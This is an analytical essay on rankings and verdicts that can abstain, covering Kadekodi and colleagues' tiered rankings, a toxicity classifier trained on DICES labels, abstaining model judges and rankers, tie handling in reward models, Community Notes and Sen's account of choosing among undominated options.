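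A publisher could restore the unanimous comparisons by listing them inside each tier. This would give a partial order, because if every voter has a transitive ranking and prefers X to Y and Y to Z, every voter also prefers X to Z. But comparisons with less than unanimous support can form loops or imply a comparison that most voters reject. In the election, B above C does neither, and adding it to the tiered ranking gives the same partial order as the nine-vote requirement.

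## Tests of tiered rankings on real data

Kadekodi and colleagues tested Selective Preference Aggregation on five datasets. At the highest dissent level, it ranked between 4.5 and 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset, and withheld the rest. When they removed a tenth of the preferences at random, it never reversed a comparison, but according to a table in their appendix, it withdrew every comparison in four of the five datasets.

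### Coverage and disagreement

The datasets have very different voters and items:

- Coaches: 100 sports journalists each named their top three for the National Basketball Association's 2020–21 Coach of the Year award. The data cover seven coaches.
- Television seasons: six fans ranked 39 seasons of the reality show *Survivor*.
- Law schools: five organisations ranked 20 American law schools.
- Departments: five rankings of 175 computer science departments, each by research output in one subfield, such as computer vision. The subfields act as voters.
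- Sushi: 5,000 people in Japan gave their preferences among ten kinds of sushi.

Kadekodi and colleagues compared the tiered rankings with Borda's, Copeland's and Kemeny's rules and with MC4, the random-walk method from web search. The table gives the results at the highest dissent level below one half. A preference between two items counts as overruled if the ranking puts them in the opposite order.

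| Dataset | Tiers | Pairs ranked | Preferences overruled | Lowest share overruled by another method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches | 4 | 71.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| Television seasons | 5 | 57.5% | 0.2% | 6.4% |
| Law schools | 15 | 95.8% | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Departments | 3 | 4.5% | 0.1% | 12.2% |
| Sushi | 10 | 100% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

Copeland's rule agrees with every comparison in a tiered ranking, so the tiered rankings overrule fewer preferences only because they rank fewer pairs. For the departments, Copeland's ranking overrules 12.2 per cent of preferences and the tiered ranking overrules 0.1 per cent. Whether leaving pairs out is an improvement depends on whether anyone needed them compared.

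The tiered method does run clearly faster than Kemeny's rule on the largest dataset, which has 175 departments. An exact search found Kemeny's ranking quickly for the other four datasets, but this one was too large. The researchers used an approximate search instead, and the ranking it returned overruled 13.7 per cent of preferences, more than Copeland's ranking did.

### Where the gaps come from

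In the coaches data, most of the gaps reflect missing answers. The coverage and the number of tiers imply that three coaches had a tier each and the other four shared the last one. CBS News reported that Tom Thibodeau narrowly beat Monty Williams, by 351 points to 340, although Williams had more first-place votes, 45 to 43. At a dissent level of 49 per cent, the tiered ranking still puts one coach alone at the top.

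The four coaches in the last tier are there because few voters named them. According to the vote table in CNBC Africa's *New York's Tom Thibodeau wins 2020-21 NBA Coach of the Year Award*, third-placed Quin Snyder appeared on 75 ballots, but the next two, Doc Rivers and Nate McMillan, appeared on only 12 each. So at least 76 of the 100 voters expressed no preference between Rivers and McMillan, and the method counts them all as objectors.

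Missing answers also affect the comparisons the method does make. It ranks nothing until the dissent level reaches 26 per cent, when Thibodeau, Williams and Snyder move above the rest. Twenty-five voters left Snyder off their ballots, and at least 13 of them also left Rivers off. These voters count as objecting to ranking Snyder above Rivers, though they never compared the two.

The law school ranking has few gaps, but one is at the top, where Stanford and Yale share a tier. Kadekodi and colleagues treat the lack of a single winner as meaningful. With five strict rankings, however, one school would have beaten the other by at least 3 to 2. The two can form their own tier at this level only if at least one organisation ranked them equal, because a tie also counts as an objection.

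The departments have the lowest coverage. One department stands alone at the top, and the rest form two groups, of 3 and 171. Yet the subfields do not disagree about most pairs. Copeland's ranking contradicts only about an eighth of their preferences, though some of the others may be ties. Coverage is probably low because a few majorities against the general order chain together departments that nearly every subfield would separate.

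In the sushi data, the majorities contain no cycle, so the method returns a complete order, the same one that Copeland's and Kemeny's rules give. But this order contradicts 42.6 per cent of all preferences. The dissent level is 48 per cent in the paper's discussion and 49.98 per cent in its table, and either figure means the ranking may overrule nearly half the respondents on a pair. The tiers don't show this, so a reader would need the dissent level to see that the sushi ranking is far more contentious than the law school ranking, even though only the law school ranking has gaps.

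### Dropping a tenth of the preferences

Kadekodi and colleagues tested robustness by removing 10 per cent of the individual preferences at random and rerunning each method, repeating this 100 times. They report only the reversed comparisons in their main results. The appendix adds the comparisons that became ties or gaps, which the table below calls withdrawn. Each figure is a share of all pairs. The figures for tiered rankings are at the highest dissent level.

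| Dataset | Tiered: reversed | Tiered: withdrawn | Borda: reversed | Borda: withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaches | 0% | 28.6% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Television seasons | 0% | 57.5% (all) | 1.3% | 0% |
| Law schools | 0% | 95.8% (all) | 1.6% | 0% |
| Departments | 0% | 4.5% (all) | 0.8% | 0% |
| Sushi | 0% | 100% (all) | 0% | 0% |

The withdrawn shares in the last four rows equal the coverage in the earlier table, so nothing remains of those rankings. The zeros for reversals follow from the method's guarantee on missing answers, which rules reversals out. A ranking with a single tier also scores zero, and the method returned such a ranking for the coaches, the departments and the sushi at a dissent level of zero.

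The method withdrew rankings because it treats missing answers as objections. Suppose 55 per cent of the 5,000 sushi respondents, or 2,750 people, prefer tuna to squid. If a tenth of the answers go missing, about 2,475 supporters remain. They still make up 55 per cent of the people who answered, but less than half of the 5,000, so the method no longer ranks tuna above squid. Any comparison with less than about 55.6 per cent support is likely to fail. Average support was only 57.4 per cent, so there were probably enough failures to link all ten kinds into one tier. Borda's and Copeland's rankings did not change, because removing answers at random barely alters the proportions.

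With few voters, the losses come from a handful of pairs that happen to lose most of their answers. If all five subfields prefer one department to another, the comparison still holds with two answers missing, but not with three. The chance of losing at least three is under 1 per cent for any one pair. But the tiered ranking of departments makes nearly 700 comparisons, so a typical run would break about six, and one broken comparison can merge whole tiers.

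These results contradict Kadekodi and colleagues' claim, made beside their law-school rankings, that a comparison at dissent level τ would hold if a share τ of the preferences were dropped or changed. For the highest level, that share is 40 per cent, yet their table shows every comparison disappearing after a loss of 10 per cent. In the abstract for a later presentation, they say that the method improves reliability under changing data and deliberate manipulation. That is reasonable if reliability only means never publishing the opposite verdict. A student choosing between law schools might prefer Borda's ranking, which kept more than 98 per cent of its comparisons.

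Some reported losses are larger than expected, given how missing answers are treated. All six *Survivor* fans put the same season first. At the highest dissent level, that season loses sole first place only if at least three of the six answers comparing it with some other season go missing. If each answer has a one-in-ten chance of going missing, the season should keep sole first place in about 55 per cent of runs. A typical run should therefore keep some comparisons, but the table lists none. That entry may describe the worst of the 100 runs.

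The researchers also flipped 10 per cent of the preferences instead of removing them, and reported the same complete loss in the same four datasets. Missing answers cannot explain this loss. In the sushi data, Copeland's rule still separated all ten kinds of sushi after the flips, which normally means that the majorities contained no cycle. If so, the tiered ranking should have kept its ten tiers.

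Another figure for the sushi data is impossible. The table lists 0.2 per cent as the lowest dissent level that produces any comparison, but the comparisons at that level overrule 38 per cent of respondents on average. The code is public, so someone could rerun the tests and correct the table. For now, it is clear why the method withdraws comparisons when answers are missing, but not how many it withdraws in a typical run.

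### Labels for a toxicity classifier

Kadekodi and colleagues also used tiers to prepare training data for a classifier that detects toxic chatbot conversations. They tested whether more people would agree with a classifier trained on labels based on a tiered ranking than with one trained on majority labels.

The conversations come from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023). In them, people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The same 350 conversations were each judged by 123 raters in the United States. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if they answered yes to any of 16 questions. The questions covered misinformation and brand promotion as well as bias and dangerous content, so the verdicts reflect more than toxicity in the ordinary sense.

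Kadekodi and colleagues picked five raters at random to supply the training labels and kept the other 118 for testing. They combined the five raters' labels by majority vote, by a version of Borda's rule and by tiers, and also used an in-house expert's labels for comparison. They trained a small language model, BERT-Mini, on each set of labels.

Their measure, the balanced error rate, averages two figures for each person: the share of the conversations they called benign that the classifier calls toxic, and the share of those they called toxic that it calls benign. Random guessing scores 50 per cent.

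| What is compared | Tiered labels | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Training labels with the five raters' own labels | 28.2% | 37.8% (majority vote) |
| Classifier with the five raters' labels | 29.9% | 38.4% (Borda) |
| Classifier with the other 118 raters' labels | 39.9% | 44.5% (Borda) |

The last row matters most, because a deployed classifier mainly serves people who never labelled its training data. In that row, the tiered method's advantage over Borda's rule falls from 8.5 to 4.6 percentage points. About 60 per cent of the 118 raters had an error of 40 per cent or less under the tiered method, compared with about 20 per cent under majority vote or Borda's rule.

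Part of the tiers' advantage over majority vote may come from their graded scale, which developers can divide into toxic and benign at any point. Majority vote fixes the dividing line at half the raters, which may be a poor choice for the balanced error rate. About 60 per cent of the raters' verdicts were safe and 33 per cent unsafe, so for a typical rater, missing an unsafe conversation raises the balanced error rate nearly twice as much as a false alarm does. Calling a conversation toxic when at least two of the five raters do might therefore beat majority vote without any tiers. Kadekodi and colleagues do not report such a test. Borda's rule is a fairer comparison because its scores are graded too.

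The tiers in this study also lack the method's usual guarantee, because the researchers counted only the raters with a strict preference on each pair. A rater who only labels conversations toxic or benign ranks every toxic one above every benign one, but expresses no preference between conversations with the same label. If those ties counted as objections, most of the conversations would probably fall into one tier. With ties excluded, if one rater calls the first conversation toxic and the second benign, while the other four give both the same label, the one rater's preference counts as 100 per cent support.

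Kadekodi and colleagues acknowledge that the dissent level τ loses its standard meaning under these weights. They also say that at least one rater had a preference on every pair, but this cannot be true of the five training raters. With three possible answers each (toxic, benign or unsure), five raters can produce only 243 patterns of answers, so at least two of the 350 conversations must share a pattern, and no rater has a preference between those two. For such a pair, the formula divides zero by zero, and the researchers do not explain how they handled this.

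The choice of raters adds more uncertainty. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label, but the toxicity study drew its five from all 123. A random draw of five has a 57 per cent chance of including at least one of the 19. The results also appear to come from a single draw, and a different five raters might have produced a different gap between the methods.

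A classifier with a lower error is also not necessarily safer. Kadekodi and colleagues take the large error of the expert's labels as a sign that many users disagree with the expert. Aroyo and colleagues found that experts and the majority of raters differed on 34 per cent of the conversations. In most of those cases, the expert called the conversation unsafe and the majority called it safe. Some of these disagreements may be matters of taste, but others may involve risks that most raters missed.

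The finished classifier labels every conversation toxic or benign, even those that split the raters, so the study tests tiers as a way to produce training labels but doesn't test the value of abstaining when raters disagree. Repeating the study with other panels of five would be easy, since Aroyo and colleagues collected so many ratings partly so that researchers could resample panels of ordinary size. There appears to be no such repetition, independent replication, published criticism or outside use of the method from 2025 or 2026.

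## Learned rankers, model judges and rating systems that can abstain

A learned ranker predicts comparisons that nobody has made. Developers fit it to past judgements so that it can score any new item, and it ranks items by their scores. It therefore orders every pair, including those on which its prediction is little better than chance. A ranker that may abstain can withhold its least reliable predictions, so that the rest are right more often.

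Suppose a ranker returns ABCD and has to predict how the next voter will order each pair, and future voters split as the first eleven did. It will be wrong about A and C six times in eleven, about A and B four times, about B and C twice, and about D never. Withholding the riskiest pairs one at a time lowers the error rate:

| Pairs withheld | Coverage | Errors among ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 18.2% |
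| A and C | 5 of 6 | 10.9% |
| A and C, A and B | 4 of 6 | 4.5% |
| All pairs among A, B and C | 3 of 6 | 0% |

A prediction can be risky because the ranker has seen too few similar cases or because people disagree about the pair. More data can remove only the first risk, just as it can fill only Sen's tentative gaps and not his assertive ones. If a ranker learned the 6–5 split on A and C exactly and switched to ranking C above A, it would still be wrong about five of the eleven voters.

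### The best pairs to withhold

Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, worked out which pairs a given ranker should withhold. They describe abstention by a selection function *g*, which equals 1 for a pair that the ranker orders and 0 for a pair that it withholds. Coverage is the average of *g* over all pairs. The selective risk is the error rate among the ranked pairs:

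selective risk = average of (error × *g*) / coverage.

The user sets a minimum coverage *c*, and the method looks for the selection function with the lowest selective risk. An older approach assigns a fixed penalty to each abstention, but Ferrara and colleagues argue that few users could say how bad an abstention is relative to an error. A minimum coverage is easier to set. If a company's recruiters have time to review a fifth of the comparisons between job candidates, they can set *c* at 80 per cent.

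The best rule uses each pair's conditional risk, the probability that the ranker's prediction for that pair is wrong. It ranks every pair whose risk is below a threshold β and abstains on those above it. The coverage target determines β. If many pairs have a risk of exactly β, the rule ranks a random share of them to reach the target.

No rule does better than a threshold on risk, because a swap would improve any other rule. If a rule ranked a pair with a risk of 40 per cent and withheld an equally common pair with a risk of 20 per cent, swapping them would lower the error rate and keep the coverage the same.

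The proof assumes that the true risks are known. In practice, Ferrara and colleagues estimate them from the ranker's scores with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. If X's score exceeds Y's by *d*, then

P(X over Y) = 1/(1 + θe⁻ᵈ) and P(Y over X) = 1/(1 + θeᵈ),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With θ at 1, ties never happen and the formula is the usual one. The researchers set θ so that two items with equal scores tie as often as pairs in the data do on average. The estimated risk is 1 minus the largest of the three probabilities.

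This rule withholds pairs with a moderate score gap before it withholds the closest pairs. In one of their datasets, about 72 per cent of pairs are ties, which puts θ at about 6. When two documents have equal scores, the method then predicts a tie with 72 per cent confidence. At a gap of 3, it predicts with 77 per cent confidence that the higher-scoring document is better. It is least certain at a gap of about 1.8, where a tie and a win each have a probability of about 49 per cent. The method therefore treats a tie as a prediction that can be right or wrong, not as an abstention.

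### Tests on search data

Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on four public collections of search queries and documents. The largest, Web-30k, has more than 30,000 queries with about 125 documents each, and the smallest, the medical collection OHSUMED, has 106 queries. Assessors had graded each document's relevance on a three- or five-grade scale, depending on the collection, and documents with the same grade counted as ties. The researchers trained standard rankers, set the threshold on separate data, and tried coverage targets from 99 down to 70 per cent.

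Accuracy on the ranked pairs rose as coverage fell on all four collections. Withholding pairs at random left accuracy flat. Actual coverage was within about 0.1 percentage points of the target on three collections and 0.2 on OHSUMED. The shares of wins, losses and ties among the ranked pairs hardly changed, so the method did not gain accuracy by, for example, ranking only ties.

The choice of risk estimate mattered. Entropy, a common measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the outcomes, did worse than random withholding when the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formulas. They attribute this to the flat probabilities these formulas produce. The dataset with many ties shows how entropy can fail. Entropy is higher at a gap of 1, where a tie has a 64 per cent probability, than at a gap of 2, where the most likely outcome has only 55 per cent, so a rule based on entropy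 withholds the safer prediction first.

These tests measure agreement with one assessor's grades, so they can't show how the method treats pairs on which people disagree. The coverage target also fixes the share of pairs the ranker orders, but doesn't guarantee that it orders them accurately. At 80 per cent coverage, the ranker orders four-fifths of the pairs and leaves the rest to people, however easy or hard the pairs are. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume people will order the withheld pairs correctly.

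### Keeping the accepted pairs consistent

If a ranker withholds the riskiest pairs, the remaining comparisons may not form a partial order. In the second row of the election table, the ranker puts A above B and B above C but withholds the comparison between A and C, whereas a partial order would require A above C. A seven-vote requirement leaves the same gap.

Weiwei Cheng, Eyke Hüllermeier and others had addressed this problem in 2010 and 2012. They studied label ranking, where a model predicts how a particular person would order a fixed set of options, such as ten kinds of sushi. Their models predicted a probability for each pairwise preference and kept only the preferences whose probability exceeded a threshold. In the 2012 paper, they took the probabilities from a single distribution over complete rankings. They proved that, for two common families of distributions, the accepted pairs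 always form a partial order.

The reason is easy to see when the probabilities come from scores. If A's score exceeds B's by enough to pass the threshold, and B's exceeds C's by enough, then A's exceeds C's by even more. The rewards fitted to the election predict that 53 per cent prefer B to A, 62 per cent prefer A to C and 65 per cent prefer B to C. With a threshold of 60 per cent, the model ranks A and B above C, and all three above D, but does not rank A against B. This is a valid partial order, but six of the eleven voters prefer C to A. Using scores guarantees consistency by ruling out cycles, so when a cycle does exist, some of the model's confidence is misplaced.

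### Ties in feedback data

People who compare a language model's answers can often declare a tie, and so can model judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of human annotators. A typical prompt in *TrustJudge* (2025) asks the judge to end with one of three letters, for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. The standard Bradley-Terry model doesn't allow ties, so developers must drop them, convert them or extend the model.

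*Reward Lightning* (2026) extends this approach to train a reward model for generated videos. It reports that models trained with the standard loss often give tied videos clearly different rewards. Its version of the loss includes a tie parameter, set to 5. If this parameter works like θ above, two videos with equal rewards tie 67 per cent of the time. Training on ties then brings the rewards of tied videos closer together, while videos with a clear winner keep a wide gap.

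It is less clear how much the treatment of ties affects the final ranking. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 45,900 comparisons of Chinese paintings from fifteen experts, who could choose either painting or a tie. The researchers scored the paintings with a Bradley-Terry model that includes ties and with Elo, the rating system from chess. The two methods agreed on 98.5 per cent of pairs. But both fixed the scale using the same reference paintings, whose ratings the experts largely agreed on. Without these references, the two sets of scores diverged substantially, so the close match is weak evidence that the choice of method doesn't matter.

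A tie model has one tie parameter for the whole dataset, so it predicts the same tie rate for any two answers with equal rewards, whether annotators called them equal or split evenly between them. If developers code "unsure" as a tie, they also lose the distinction between annotators who were unsure and those who judged the answers equal.

### What happens to the pairs that a filter removes

Another approach is to train only on pairs with a clear verdict. Xue, Liu and Hu (2026), in *ZooWork-ShopRanker*, describe such a filter at a company that builds product search. They took pairs of adjacent products from the company's existing search results and asked three model judges from different developers which product better suited the shopper's query. Each judge saw the pair in both orders. A judge that declared a tie, or chose different products in the two orders, counted as abstaining. The researchers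 kept a pair if at least one judge chose a product and none chose the other.

Of 23,000 pairs, 10,511 passed the filter. It removed 12,350 because every judge abstained, having no stable preference, and only 139 because two judges chose different products.

The pairs that passed also varied in clarity. All three judges chose the same product on 1,843, two did on 4,445, and a single judge decided the other 4,223. Every ranking system that Xue and colleagues tested was 20 to 26 percentage points less accurate on pairs decided by one judge than on those decided by three. The judges also abstained at very different rates. One chose a product on 93 per cent of the pairs that passed and another on 19 per cent, so the first judge's preferences largely determined the labels that depended on a single judge.

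These pairs form a benchmark, but a panel with similar rules labelled the company's training data. The researchers also tried to collect more labels on pairs that were difficult for their ranker, but the judges found those pairs ambiguous too, so more labels of the same kind would not have helped.

Even after training on filtered data, the ranker gives every product a score, so it orders the kind of pair on which all three judges abstained. Its benchmark accuracy doesn't measure how well it orders such pairs, although they made up more than half of the original sample.

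In the election, a reward model can still rank pairs that the filter removed. Suppose a developer keeps only pairs on which at least nine of the eleven annotators agree. The remaining data compare A only with D. An unrestricted reward model with a small penalty for large rewards still ranks the answers BACD. The comparison of B with C moves their rewards apart, and A's reward stays between them because no comparison with either moves it. Seven annotators prefer A to B and six prefer C to A, so the model contradicts the majority on both pairs the developer left out as too contested.

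A real reward model scores such cases by the features of the text. If annotators agree in preferring detailed answers to cooking questions, the model may apply that preference to a political question on which the filter removed every comparison. The toxicity classifier trained on tiered labels had the same limitation. To abstain in use, a model needs the contested pairs, or at least a record of which pairs were contested.

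### Model judges that decline to answer

A judge can instead abstain at the time of use. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let the user set the largest acceptable error rate, and their method accepts as many verdicts as it can within that limit. Ferrara and colleagues do the reverse, fixing the coverage and minimising the errors.

The method first corrects for position bias, the tendency of model judges to favour the answer in a particular position. It shows the judge the two answers in both orders and averages the probabilities given to each answer. If a judge gives answer X a probability of 90 per cent when X comes first and 30 per cent when it comes second, the average is 60 per cent. A judge that always chose the first answer with complete confidence would average 50 per cent for each answer, which the method treats as maximal uncertainty.

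It then sets a threshold using pairs that people have already judged. With an error limit of 10 per cent, the number of errors among the accepted verdicts, plus one, must not exceed a tenth of those verdicts. A threshold that accepts 100 verdicts passes if at most nine are wrong, and one that accepts fewer than ten always fails. The method picks the loosest threshold that passes. The added one allows for the next, unseen pair, and is enough to prove that the error rate will stay within the limit on average, provided that new pairs resemble the old ones.

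Badshah and colleagues tested this on 2,000 pairs from each of three public collections of human judgements, using open models released in 2024 as judges. The table shows some of the results with the limit at 10 per cent:

| Judge | Test data | Errors without abstention | Coverage | Errors among accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 26.9% | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MT-Bench | 24.5% | 54.3% | 9.8% |
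| Llama-3.1-70B | Chatbot Arena | 19.8% | 58.3% | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | RewardBench | 12.0% | 98.3% | 9.8% |

A stricter limit greatly reduces coverage. At 5 per cent, the Llama judge covered only 7 per cent of MT-Bench. Many of the withheld verdicts would also have been right, since the accuracy figures for Chatbot Arena imply that the Llama judge agreed with the human choice on about 68 per cent of the pairs where it abstained.

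Before the test, the researchers removed all pairs that people had called ties, so the guarantee covers only pairs for which people have a preference. In ordinary use nobody can remove ties beforehand, and a judge that must name a winner is always wrong about them.

### Passing hard cases to a stronger judge

When a model judge withholds a verdict, the comparison can go to another judge. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, ordered Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from cheapest to most expensive. Each pair starts with the cheapest model and moves to the next only if the current model's confidence is too low. If GPT-4's confidence is also too low, the system abstains.

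To measure confidence, they simulated a panel of annotators. They gave the model examples of one annotator's choices, asked it to judge the new pair, and repeated this with examples from other annotators. Confidence is high when the simulated annotators agree. Where the data had only one human judgement per pair, they varied the examples instead of the annotator.

The guarantee is stricter than SCOPE's because it must hold for at least 90 per cent of the possible samples of human judgements used to set the thresholds, not only on average. On Chatbot Arena data, with a target of 85 per cent agreement with people, the system gave verdicts on 63 per cent of pairs and met the target in 91 per cent of 1,000 runs. GPT-4 gave only 17.5 per cent of the verdicts. GPT-4 alone, without abstaining, agreed with people on 78 per cent of pairs.

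Most of the simulated annotators added little coverage. With five, the system cost almost three times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every pair. With one, it cost a third less than GPT-4, and coverage fell only from 63 to 61 per cent. The models are now old, but the design is still in use. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) accepts an inexpensive judge's confident verdicts and sends the rest to a stronger model, whose decision is final.

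Whether a stronger judge can help depends on why the first one was uncertain. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements for each of a set of Chatbot Arena pairs and measured the average share of annotators who agreed with the majority. It was 90 per cent for pairs that the system judged and 82 per cent for pairs on which it abstained, so to some extent the system abstained more often when people disagreed. But if three to five annotators chose at random, the average would be 69 to 75 per cent. People therefore probably did have a clear preference on many of the pairs on which the system abstained, and the models failed to predict it.

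For pairs like these, the right remedy is a better judge or more information. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a system that checks answers to factual questions. When its judge is uncertain, the system retrieves evidence from the web and asks the judge again. If the judge is still uncertain, the system abstains and flags the case for a person.

When people are evenly divided on a pair, there is no majority preference for a stronger judge to find. Its verdict may be more confident, but about half the people will still disagree with it. Asking one person doesn't help either, because that person's answer is just one more vote. If a system always gives a final verdict, as *JEV-as-a-Judge* does, its output doesn't distinguish these pairs from the ones the stronger judge could settle.

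### Community Notes

Community Notes, on the social network X, withholds a verdict unless people with different viewpoints agree. Volunteers write short notes that correct posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful or not. X shows a note to the public only if the system classes it as helpful. Until March 2022, a simple majority decided this. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that X then announced that a note would need support from "enough people from different points of view".

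The system never asks raters about their politics. It infers their viewpoints from how they have rated other notes, using a technique called matrix factorisation. In outline, it models each rating as

rating = average + rater's leniency + note's intercept + (rater's factor × note's factor).

*Request a Note* (2025) explains the two numbers that describe a note. The factor measures how far the note divides raters along the main line of disagreement, and the intercept measures how helpful raters find it after the model accounts for that division. The note's status depends mainly on the intercept. The researchers rebuilt the algorithm and reproduced 99.7 per cent of the official statuses.

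A simplified case shows the difference from majority rule. Suppose one camp has 70 raters and the other has 30, with a helpful rating counted as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0. All 70 rate the first note helpful, and all 30 rate it unhelpful. Leaving aside the average and the raters' leniency, the model can fit these ratings with an intercept of 0.5, plus 0.5 for the first camp and minus 0.5 for the second. Sixty per cent of each camp rate a second note helpful, so its intercept is 0.6. The second note scores higher, although only 60 raters support it and 70 support the first.

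A new note starts with the status "needs more ratings" and needs at least five ratings before it can become helpful or not helpful. Its status can change for two weeks and is then permanent. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes how a note already on display can lose its helpful status during that time and disappear.

Most notes never get a verdict. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1.8 million notes written up to July 2025 and found that 88.5 per cent still needed more ratings. Raters had reached a verdict, favourable or unfavourable, on the other 11.5 per cent. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) found a similar share still without a verdict, 87.9 per cent, among some 30,000 notes on health. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) reports that the share of notes rated helpful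 had been broadly falling since May 2024.

Successful notes are also slow. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that posts received their first helpful note after 65.7 hours on average, though the median was 15.3 because a minority of very late notes raises the average. The voting rule accounts for only part of this delay. Notes took an average of 21.7 hours (median 6.2) to go from being written to reaching helpful status, which suggests that much of the delay comes before anyone has written the note. In the health data, the median was 10.4 hours from the post to the first note and another 7.2 hours to a verdict.

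The status "needs more ratings" covers both causes of abstention, since some notes never receive five ratings and others receive many, but from raters who divide along the usual lines. *Beyond the Crowd* attributes the undecided health notes to a shortage of votes, while Razuvayevskaya and colleagues name both causes but do not measure how much each contributes. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) finds that volunteers concentrate on a small share of the content and leave many notes with little attention, which suggests that the shortage matters.

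If X sent neglected notes to more raters, some would get a verdict. But a note with hundreds of ratings, a large factor and a low intercept would stay undecided even with more raters from the same camps, so its status, "Needs More Ratings", is misleading. X publishes the individual ratings, so researchers could count the undecided notes of each kind.

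## Choosing when the ranking is silent

X does not show a Community Note that is still undecided, so the note fares no better than one that raters found unhelpful. This suggests a general objection to abstention:

1. Somebody has to make a decision.
2. A ranking with gaps may not determine it, because several items may have nothing ranked above them.
3. Something other than the ranking must then determine it.
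4. Abstaining therefore does not stop the group from overruling people. It only hands the choice to whoever acts next.

A collective ranking does not always require a collective choice. When a ranking of law schools is published, each applicant makes their own choice. But a council with money for only one building plan has to pick one. In 1997, Sen used the term "decisional inescapability" to mean that people may have to choose before they have finished judging the options.

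### Sen's case for undominated items

In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) distinguishes optimal options from maximal ones. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal, or undominated, if no other is better. When a transitive ranking covers every pair, the optimal and maximal options are the same. In the nine-vote partial order, A and B are maximal but neither is optimal. Sen argues that choosing either is reasonable, whereas choosing C or D is not.

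Weymark points out that a finite list always contains an undominated item. If you start with any item and keep moving to one ranked above it, transitivity prevents you from returning to an earlier item, so you eventually reach one with nothing ranked above it.

Sen illustrates the point with Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it could not tell which was better. Either haystack was better than starving, so the ass had good reason to eat from one, even without believing them equally good.

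He adds that many decisions need only part of a ranking. Adam Smith, Condorcet and Mary Wollstonecraft all argued for abolishing slavery without needing to agree first on what a perfectly just society would look like. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, make a similar case for environmental policy and pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters. In the election, a committee that has to drop one of the four items can drop D with everyone's agreement.

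But Sen accepts the third premise. He says that reasoning alone cannot settle which maximal option to choose, so the chooser is free to pick any of them. This freedom is harmless when one person decides alone. Sen imagines someone who can prevent only one of two attacks. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people. He thinks this person could reasonably choose to prevent either one. In a group, however, whoever makes the final choice has this freedom, and the other members may care a great deal about how that person uses it.

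The objection therefore has force for groups, but the word "only" in the last step is wrong. Under the nine-vote requirement, whoever makes the final choice may pick A or B, but not C or D.

### How the order of votes picks the winner

The tiered ranking and the strong Pareto rule both leave A, B and C undominated. If the group chooses among them by successive majority votes, the result depends on the order of the votes, which is the path dependence Arrow wanted to avoid. The item introduced last always wins because the only item that could have beaten it has already lost, so a chair who sets the order can choose the winner.

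Voters may anticipate this. If they vote first on A against B, and the winner then faces C, they know that C would beat A but lose to B. A first vote for A is therefore in effect a vote for C, and B wins against C by 9 votes to 2.

| First vote | Introduced last | Winner if voters vote honestly | Winner if voters look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | C | C | B |
| B against C | A | A | C |
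| C against A | B | B | A |

Looking ahead changes the winner but leaves the chair just as powerful, since each item still wins under one of the three orders.

A shorter list removes this power. The nine-vote order leaves only A and B, and A wins a single vote between them by 7 to 4. That vote overrules the four people whose objection kept A and B unranked. If a group always finishes this way, its high agreement requirement protects nobody from being outvoted on the final choice. The published ranking still shows which comparisons had broad support.

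### Other ways to finish

A tie-breaking rule announced in advance leaves nobody any discretion. But if it settles every comparison the ranking leaves open, the ranking and the tie-breaker together form a complete procedure, and Arrow's theorem applies to it. The choice of tie-breaker can also change the winner. Among A, B and C, Borda's rule picks B and Kemeny's picks A.

A lottery treats the remaining items alike, and nobody can influence the result. American states sometimes settle tied elections this way. But an even draw among A, B and C gives C the same chance as B, although nine of the eleven voters prefer B to C. The group could instead draw from the nine-vote shortlist, or weight the chances by the pairwise counts, as a maximal lottery does. Over many small decisions, a lottery gives each side some wins, but in a single irreversible decision the losing side gets nothing.

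Further deliberation may close a gap that Sen would call tentative. If two of the four BCAD voters came to prefer A to B, A would have the nine votes it needs. But Sen says that advising people to reflect more evades the question when they must choose now. A group therefore still needs a deadline for deliberation and a way to choose if the gap remains.

A named decision-maker can use information that the ballots lack, such as how strongly people feel, and everyone knows whom to hold responsible. But this person may simply follow their own preference. The group can require reasons for the choice and limit it to undominated items, but it cannot remove all discretion.

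The remaining option is to keep the status quo. This takes no effort, and a group can do it without deciding to.

### When a gap protects the status quo

A group can interpret gaps in the ranking in favour of the status quo in two ways. One is to keep the current item unless the ranking has a single best item. If D is the current item, the group then keeps D because A and B are both undominated, even though all eleven voters rank D last. Like Buridan's ass, the group ends up with a worse option because it can't choose between two better ones. It can avoid this mistake without lowering its agreement requirement.

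The more sensible policy is to keep the current item unless the ranking places another above it. The same eleven ballots then give different results depending on where the group starts:

| Current item | Result under the nine-vote requirement | Largest majority for an alternative the group rejects |
|---|---|---|
| A | A stays | 6 of 11 prefer C |
| B | B stays | 7 of 11 prefer A |
| C | B replaces it | None |
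| D | A or B replaces it | None |

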